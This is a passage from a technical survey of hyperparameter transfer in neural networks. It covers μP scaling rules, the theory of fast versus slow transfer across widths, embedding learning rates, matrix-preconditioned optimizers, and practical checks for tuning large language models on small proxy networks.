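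The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure alignment with different norms. An n × n matrix of independent random entries of size 1, unrelated to its input, lengthens a typical input by a factor of about √n. Alignment measured by typical entries divides this factor by the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is n, and gives about 1/√n. Alignment measured by the operator norm divides it by about 2√n and gives about 1/2 at every width. So although full alignment predicts a flat operator-norm ratio, an update spread over many random directions can also produce one.

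The directly measured sizes of ΔW z are better evidence for Haas's position. They followed the full-alignment predictions in perceptrons of moderate width and in transformers trained with Adam.

Alignment also changes as updates accumulate over many steps, but nobody has established whether it rises or falls. Noise from different batches partly cancels when updates are summed, while a lasting signal adds up, so the total change could stay aligned after single updates have lost their alignment. Everett and colleagues suggest that for the output layer in μP, the sum may instead be less aligned than each update. Measuring the alignment of both single updates and their sum in the same long run would settle this.

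The single-step measurement seems more relevant for setting a learning rate late in training, because the rate controls the next step, but the accumulated change is the right quantity for judging whether a network approaches a feature-learning limit.

### Runs that get longer as models get wider

All three groups compared widths mainly at a fixed number of steps, but larger models usually train for longer. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) held the width at 256 and trained for 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps with AdamW. The best peak learning rate fell roughly as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of steps, even though μP had transferred it well across widths at 5,000 steps.

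If the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, then at fixed depth and batch size the number of training steps T grows as n², where n is the width. Quadrupling the width therefore requires 16 times as many steps, and the cube-root rule multiplies the learning rate by about 0.4, in addition to any change that μP prescribes.

Keeping ηω constant across widths also becomes doubtful in this setting. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), the best learning rate drifted down with width when models were trained under this rule on 20 tokens per parameter. The paper proposes shrinking ηω as 1/n², which keeps the total decay over the run, ηωT, constant. The loss curves still changed shape across widths, and the paper notes that no basic principle requires the total decay to be constant. Everett and colleagues likewise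 found that such runs probably need learning rates that fall faster with width than in their 50,000-step experiments.

### A check for a particular network

Testing alignment in a real network requires training it at two widths, ideally one 16 times the other, with the same optimizer, batch size, warmup and weight decay as the planned run.

1. Save the initial weights W₀ and choose a fixed set of test inputs.
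2. At steps spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, record each layer's weights W, its inputs z and the change δW from the latest step, leaving out the part due to weight decay.
3. Compute the alignment ratio (‖δW z‖/‖W z‖) / (‖δW‖/‖W‖), using the square root of the sum of squares for every norm.
4. Compute the typical entries of (W − W₀)z and of W₀(z − z₀), where z₀ are the inputs that the initial network gives to the same layer.
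5. Divide each value for the wide network by the value for the narrow one, and compare the results with the table.

| Quantity, when n grows 16-fold | Fully aligned | Not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment ratio in hidden layers | × 4 | × 1 |
| (W − W₀)z in hidden layers, Adam with η ∝ 1/n | × 1 | × 0.25 |
| W₀(z − z₀) in the output layer, SP | × 4 | × 1 |

The second row assumes that the accumulated weight changes are proportional to η, so it is most reliable before weight decay has replaced much of the initial weights. The first row has no such restriction. If its value falls from 4 to 1 early in the run, the relative weight updates should be similar at both widths for the rest of training. With AdamW and a fixed number of steps, the simplest way to achieve this is to multiply ω by the same factor that η is divided by.

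The test has to continue well past the warmup. In Kosson's experiments with fixed weight norms, μP's scaling would have looked correct in a 100-step run but wrong in a 1,000-step run.

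## Using a small network to set the hyperparameters of a large one

A large language model is too expensive to train many times, so its developers can't tune its learning rate by trial and error. In hyperparameter transfer, they instead run the trials on a narrower version of the same network (the proxy) and copy the best settings to the full-sized network (the target). This is the main practical use of infinite-width theory. It works only if the proxy's best settings are close to the target's, which depends on how fast the finite-size corrections shrink as width increases.

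### Tuning a proxy and copying the result

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced this procedure for networks in μP, under the name μTransfer. If the target is r times as wide as the proxy, μP converts the values for Adam as follows:

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | ÷ r | ÷ r |
| Output | ÷ r² | ÷ r |

With a proxy of width 256 and a target of width 4,096, the width ratio r is 16. The learning rate of the hidden layers falls by a factor of 16, but the embedding keeps the proxy's rate. Attention scores must also be scaled by 1/k instead of 1/√k if the head size k grows with width.

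The procedure works for the learning rate and its schedule, momentum, initial variances and fixed multipliers inside the network. It is unreliable for dropout and other regularization, because the right amount depends on the size of both the dataset and the network. In tests on small transformers, settings generally transferred well once the small proxy network had a width of about 256, four layers, batches of 32 sequences and 5,000 training steps.

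One experiment used a German-to-English translation model with 40 million parameters as the target. The same compute was enough to test 5 random settings on the target or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions of the whole search, the median BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 without it. The lower quartiles were 35.27 and 33.62, so the proxy mainly reduced the risk of a poor search result. When the experimenters copied settings from a proxy in SP, training diverged.

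For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, a search over 256 settings on a 13-million-parameter proxy took about as much compute as one full training run. The settings it found lowered the test loss from 1.731 to 1.683. The largest test used a 40-million-parameter proxy for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the final run, which reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. The rerun also encoded token positions differently and used 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, so the settings may not explain the whole difference.

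### How fast the best setting must converge

In these experiments, the wide target networks reached a lower loss than their proxies, so the proxies' loss was still far from its infinite-width value. Yet the proxies' best learning rate was already close to the targets'. *Tensor Programs V* calls this a theoretical puzzle. Proving that the best learning rate has an infinite-width limit would not solve it, because the rate might approach its limit as slowly as the loss does.

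Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, compare three quantities at width n:

- the loss gap, between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width
- the hyperparameter gap, between the best settings at the two widths
- the transfer penalty, the extra loss of an infinitely wide network trained with the best settings for width n

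Near its minimum, the infinite-width loss is roughly a parabola in the hyperparameter, so the penalty is proportional to the square of the hyperparameter gap. If the loss gap falls as n^(−α) and the hyperparameter gap as n^(−β), the penalty falls as n^(−2β). It shrinks faster than the loss gap only if

β > α/2

which Ghosh and colleagues call fast transfer.

If the loss curves at width n and infinite width differ by at most ε at every setting, the proxy's best setting gives the infinite network a loss within 2ε of its minimum. Provided the curve has a true minimum and not a flat bottom, the hyperparameter gap is then at most of order √ε, so the exponent β is at least α/2. In the limit of large budgets, transfer with the right parameterization therefore matches or beats direct tuning.

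To compare the two, let F be the compute budget and suppose that one run at width n costs n². Tuning h hyperparameters on a grid with spacing s takes s^(−h) runs and leaves an error of about s² in the loss. If one chooses the width and spacing as well as possible, the remaining excess loss is of order

- direct tuning: F^(−2α/(hα + 4))
- transfer: F^(−α/2) + F^(−2β/(hβ + 2))

In the second line, the first term is the target network's loss gap, and the second comes from errors in the hyperparameters copied from the small network. At β = α/2, this error term equals the result of direct tuning, so transfer has no advantage over tuning the target directly.

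Ghosh and colleagues trained four-layer Llama-style transformers with Adam and μP on Wikitext-103, at widths from 128 to 2,048. The loss gap fell as n^(−0.52), so transfer is fast if β exceeds 0.26. This condition is not demanding, since it only requires the error in the best learning rate to shrink by a factor of more than 1.20 when the width doubles. The table below uses α = 0.52 and an assumed β of 0.5.

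| Hyperparameters tuned | Exponent of F, direct | Exponent of F, transfer | Excess loss after 100 times the compute, direct | Excess loss after 100 times the compute, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.23 | −0.26 | × 0.35 | × 0.30 |
| 3 | −0.19 | −0.26 | × 0.42 | × 0.30 |
| 5 | −0.16 | −0.22 | × 0.48 | × 0.36 |

Transfer helps more when there are more settings to tune. When only the learning rate is tuned, raising β above 0.30 brings no benefit, because the target's own loss gap then dominates. The formulas leave out constants, which may matter more than the exponents at practical sizes.

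Measuring β in a large network is hard because it requires a fine grid of learning rates at every width and an estimate of the infinite-width optimum. The evidence for the transformers is more direct, since the learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal at every width up to 2,048.

### Fast transfer, slow transfer and a sudden jump

Ghosh and colleagues prove fast transfer for the ridge penalty in the random-features model that Mei and Montanari solved. When the number of training examples, the input dimension d and the width n grow together, the loss gap is of order d/n, and the error in the best ridge penalty is at most of that order. The transfer penalty is therefore at most of order (d/n)². Making the proxy ten times as wide reduces the loss gap tenfold and the bound on the transfer penalty a hundredfold.

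Transfer was slow for a two-layer ReLU network trained with μP and Adam to classify random 64-dimensional inputs as inside or outside a ball. The best learning rate had a limit but kept drifting upwards with width, and the fitted hyperparameter gap shrank only as the square root of the loss gap (β = α/2). Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the task caused the slow transfer, because a two-layer network needs an enormous number of units to represent a ball.

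In a third example, a two-layer network learned a function that depends on a few directions in its input. The best learning rate looked stable until it shifted abruptly at width 8,192, and the old value clearly performed poorly in wider networks. All three examples follow the recommended μP scaling rules, so μP alone does not guarantee useful transfer.

### A few directions may decide the learning rate

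To explain why transfer is usually fast, Ghosh and colleagues split the fall in the loss into contributions from different directions. For a weight matrix with gradient G and update δW, the first-order change in the loss is the sum of the eigenvalues of

½ (Gᵀ δW + δWᵀ G)

They add up the k largest eigenvalues and sum the result over layers and training steps. Before this, they average the weights over recent steps, which removes oscillations and makes the first-order sum match the real change in the loss almost exactly.

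They hypothesize that the top k directions behave almost identically at all but the smallest widths and determine the best learning rate. The remaining directions account for the benefit of width, but their contribution varies little with the learning rate near the optimum. In the Llama-style transformers, the top 60 directions per layer produced most of the decrease in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The contribution of the remaining directions improved with width, especially late in training. The best learning rate for the top directions alone was close to the best one overall.

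This agrees well with the puzzle but is only qualitative evidence. The procedure also chooses k partly to make the top part match across widths.

If transfer depends on a few dominant directions, it should be worse with Muon, a recent optimizer. Muon sets all the singular values of each averaged gradient matrix to about 1, so weak directions get as large a step as strong ones. When the same transformers were trained with Muon, only about the top 10 directions matched across widths, the best learning rate shifted more, and the rate tuned at width 128 was noticeably suboptimal for the widest networks. Muon still reached a lower loss than Adam overall.

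A related optimizer, Dion, equalizes only a chosen number of directions. Capping that number at 128 greatly improved transfer, as the hypothesis predicts. But the split into top and remaining directions still looked much like Muon's, so either this split is wrong for such optimizers or something else improved the transfer.

Ghosh and colleagues also used the decomposition to rank CIFAR-10 images by how much a two-layer network relied on lower-ranked directions to learn them. The best learning rate was nearly the same at all widths for the easiest quarter of the images, but for the hardest 5% it fell as the width grew, and the rate copied from a small network was clearly suboptimal. A learning rate that transfers well for the average loss could therefore be wrong for a benchmark made up of hard cases.

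### Sharpness as an explanation

Noci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate transfers in μP because sharpness, which limits how large the learning rate can be, is nearly the same at every width. They found that consistent sharpness and learning-rate transfer went together across several parameterizations. In the NTK parameterization, sharpness fell with width and the best learning rate shifted. In residual networks with branches scaled by 1/√L, sharpness and the best learning rate both stayed nearly constant across depth when each block contained one layer, but both changed when each block contained two.

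Even in μP, the match broke down late in training with cross-entropy loss. The sharpness began to fall at a step that depended on width, and the best learning rate then shifted slightly. Deeper networks stayed below the edge of stability and still shared a best learning rate, so the learning rate can transfer without networks reaching the edge.

The main weakness of this account is that the learning rate itself sets the sharpness at the edge of stability. Two networks trained at the same learning rate can therefore have matching sharpness whether or not that rate is the best one for either.

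A solvable example shows the difference between a stable learning rate and the best one. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, study a linear network with one trained hidden matrix. Let K be the S × S matrix of inner products between the training inputs, divided by d. If the target involves both its largest eigenvalue λ₁ and its smallest positive one λ_r, the best constant learning rate in a long run at infinite width approaches

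2S/(λ₁ + λ_r)

whereas training is stable up to 2S/λ₁. With four examples and eigenvalues 7, 4, 2 and 1, the best rate is 1 and the limit of stability is 1.14. If the smallest eigenvalue were 5 and the largest still 7, the best rate would fall to 0.67 although the sharpness had not changed. Matching sharpness is therefore not enough to fix the best learning rate, even in a linear network.

### Proofs for linear networks

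Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proves that the best learning rate has a nonzero limit in linear networks of any depth. The first and last layers keep their random initial weights, and gradient descent on squared error trains the L hidden matrices between them. After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate:

f = f₀ + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_L η^L

In μP, the coefficient φ_j is of order n^(−(j−1)/2) for j ≥ 2, and f₀ also vanishes as the width n grows. The limiting output is therefore linear in η, and the squared error is a parabola with one minimum. For a single training example scaled so that ‖x‖² = d, the limiting output is ηLy, so the best learning rate is 1/L. At finite width, the best learning rate differs from 1/L by at most order 1/√n. In SP, if the learning rate is not scaled with width, its best value goes to zero as n grows.

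After two or more steps, the higher powers of η no longer vanish. Hayou still proves that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant as width grows, if the limiting loss has only one minimum. The proof doesn't give the speed of convergence, so it doesn't establish fast transfer. In experiments, the best learning rate also settled as width grew in ReLU networks trained with Adam.

Sakai and Imaizumi obtain the speed for their simpler network. For a fixed number of steps T, the loss gap and the hyperparameter gap usually both shrink as n^(−1/2), so β = α = 0.5 and transfer is fast. If T grows with the width, then the transfer penalty divided by the loss gap is of order

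T/(q√n), with q = (λ₁ − λ_r)/(λ₁ + λ_r)

Transfer therefore remains fast as long as the number of steps T grows more slowly than √n, where n is the width. At width 4,096, √n is only 64, while real training runs take many thousands of steps. The theorem does not guarantee fast transfer in such long runs, but transfer may still work, since the condition is only a sufficient one and the model is very simple. The theorem also covers only the case where the proxy and target train for the same number of steps.

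Even in this model, transfer is not always fast. If the inputs are orthogonal and of equal length, all the positive eigenvalues of K are equal, and one step with the right learning rate fits the data perfectly at infinite width. The finite-width loss gap after that step is of order 1/n and the hyperparameter gap is of order 1/√n, so β is exactly α/2. This shows that concentrating the change in loss in a few directions is not enough for fast transfer, because every gradient in this network has rank one and the top direction therefore accounts for the entire first-order change.

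### The embedding learning rate

Any rule for the learning rate can look scale-invariant once someone has fitted its dependence on width and divided it out. To compare rules fairly, Kalra and Barkeshli, in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, fit the losses from a whole sweep with

loss(ν, n) = loss_∞ + A n^(−α) + ½ C n^γ (ν − ν_∞ − B n^(−β))²

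where ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate. They score each parameterization in three ways:

- predictability: the mean squared error of this fit
- robustness: the exponent κ = α − 2β + γ, which should be negative
- final performance: how far loss_∞ lies above the best value found with any of the parameterizations

The exponent κ describes how the extra loss from a learning-rate error changes with width, relative to the loss gap. If the curvature does not depend on width, γ is zero and κ < 0 is equivalent to β > α/2.

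The study trained GPT-style models with AdamW for 10,000 steps at embedding dimensions from 128 to 2,048. Its version of SP already scales a single shared learning rate as 1/n. With this scaling, SP and μP were both robust, with strongly negative κ, and had similar limiting losses. SP's main fault was its jagged loss curves near the best learning rate, which made its prediction error about three times as large as μP's.

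For AdamW, the two parameterizations differ in four ways, and Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations. The table shows the effect of changing one of the four at a time.

| μP feature | Added to SP | Removed from μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate does not shrink with width | matches μP on all three scores | instability like SP's |
| Normalization learning rate does not shrink with width | more instability | almost no effect |
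| Attention factor 1/k | κ becomes large and positive | κ becomes large and positive |
| Smaller initial output weights | almost no effect | little effect, except instability at small widths |

The embedding learning rate accounts for most of μP's advantage here. The network looks up each token's embedding as a row instead of summing over n inputs, so the embedding's updates do not grow with width and its learning rate does not need to shrink. SP nevertheless makes that rate 16 times smaller as width goes from 128 to 2,048, which makes training slow and, surprisingly, unstable. Raising the rate early in an SP run removed the instability, while lowering it early in a μP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher. The first layer of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 showed a similar result.

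The attention result is harder to interpret. The heads had a fixed size of 64, so changing 1/√k to 1/k divided the scores by 8 at every width. It is odd that a constant factor should make transfer so much less robust. Also, κ combines three fitted exponents from runs with one random seed each.

The finding gives SP users an easy fix, but only for AdamW and models of up to about a billion parameters. Models that share one matrix between the embedding and output layers also need an output multiplier of 1/n. When the training data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, κ rose to about zero with strong weight decay, so the good scores from fixed-length runs may not carry over to runs where data grows with model size.

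### Optimizers that transform whole matrices

Unlike Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, Muon, Shampoo and SOAP transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix, which can speed up learning per step. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) derives μP rules for all three. For a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, Muon's learning rate should scale as √(n_out/n_in). In the hidden layers, it therefore stays constant as width n grows, while Adam's falls as 1/n. Applying Adam's rule to Muon makes the steps of a wide network too small.

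Even with the correct rules, the best learning rate of some of these optimizers rose steadily as the embedding dimension grew from 128 to 4,096. The problem affected versions that fix the typical size of an update's entries, such as Shampoo with its step size borrowed from Adam. If an n × n update has entries of typical size 1, the most it can stretch any input is

n/√s

where s is its stable rank, roughly the number of directions with large singular values. The infinite-width limit fixes the number of steps and the batch size, so s stays bounded and the stretch grows as n. In practice a batch contains far more tokens than the layer has units, and these optimizers deliberately strengthen the weak directions. The stable rank can then grow with n. If it grew in proportion, going from width 128 to 4,096 would make the update √32 = 5.7 times weaker than μP intends, and the best learning rate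 would rise to compensate.

SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system, went wrong in the first few steps of training. In the infinite-width limit, the rotated gradient has only a few large entries, but at realistic widths and batch sizes it has many.

Qiu and colleagues found two fixes. Blocking divides each matrix into blocks of fixed size, such as 128 × 128, and transforms them separately, so widening the network adds blocks without changing how each one is transformed. Spectral normalization measures the most each update can stretch an input and rescales the update so that this maximum is exactly √(n_out/n_in), instead of relying on the infinite-width estimate. This adds only two matrix-vector products per layer and step. Either fix restored good hyperparameter transfer where μP alone had failed.

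The advantage of Muon, SOAP and Shampoo over AdamW depends on how their hyperparameters are scaled. With μP and suitably scaled weight decay, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as these optimizers to reach the same loss, for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the learning rate and weight decay were held constant across model sizes, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. When Muon used scaling that works for AdamW, AdamW needed less than 1.1 times as much compute as Muon at 1.4 billion parameters.

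Muon's good results here seem to conflict with its weaker transfer on Wikitext-103. A further experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, with GPT-2 models on web text, may explain the difference. Muon's best learning rate again moved with width, but the loss curve was so flat that the copied value was still nearly optimal. The harm from a given shift in the best setting is proportional to the curvature of the loss.

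### Checks before a large run

A coordinate check is a useful first test. It involves training the network at several widths with the copied settings and recording the typical change in each layer's output, in the attention scores and in the logits over the first few steps. In μP these changes should not depend on width. The measurement is worth repeating after about 1,000 steps, because the optimizers with fixed entry sizes passed the early check and failed the later one.

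The next step is to compare the loss curves. With the same base settings, a wider μP network should have a training loss at least as low as a narrower one throughout training, apart from noise. *Tensor Programs V* found this for four-layer GPT-3-style models from width 256 to 32,768. This comparison can find implementation errors with little compute, since the curves often separate early.

Next, sweep the learning rate at three or more widths and fit a parabola to the lowest points at each. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the width from 256 to 512 lowers the best ν by 0.3, and doubling it again lowers it by 0.2. If the shifts keep shrinking by the same factor of 1.5, the remaining shift is 0.2/(1.5 − 1) = 0.4, and the value tuned at width 256 is 0.9 too high for a very wide network. If the loss curve has a curvature of 0.04, then

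penalty = ½ · 0.04 · 0.9² = 0.016

A value tuned at width 1,024 would be only 0.4 too high, which costs 0.003.

These small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that the loss of language models falls so slowly with compute, with an exponent as low as 0.05, that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. At a loss of 3, the penalty of 0.016 corresponds to about 11% of the compute, and 0.003 to about 2%. Using the larger proxy is worthwhile if the extra tuning takes less compute than the difference between these two amounts.

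The proxy should also match the target's batch size and, as far as possible, its training length, since both can change the best learning rate. If the target will train for longer than the proxy, the sweep should cover at least two training lengths. It should also include a separate plot of score against learning rate for each benchmark of hard examples that matters for the final model.

The final step is to train the largest intermediate network that the compute budget allows at half, one and two times the copied learning rate. If the middle value gives the lowest loss, and loss plotted against the log of the learning rate is roughly a parabola, the optimum for that network is within a factor of about 1.4 of the copied rate.

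| Sign of failure | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A wider network has a higher training loss | error in the μP implementation, or overly large steps | repeat the coordinate check layer by layer |
| The best learning rate moves the same way at each doubling | slow transfer, or a scaling rule that does not suit the optimizer | use a wider proxy and extrapolate the drift; for matrix optimizers, add blocking or spectral normalization |
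| The loss is jagged near the best learning rate | embedding learning rate too low | stop reducing it with width |
| The best learning rate is stable in short runs but not in long ones | changing alignment, weight decay or overfitting | tune at the target's run length |
| The best learning rate jumps between two widths | possibly a part of the task that narrow networks do not learn | use only proxies wider than the jump |

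A jump is the hardest failure to guard against, because a sweep that stops below it gives no warning.
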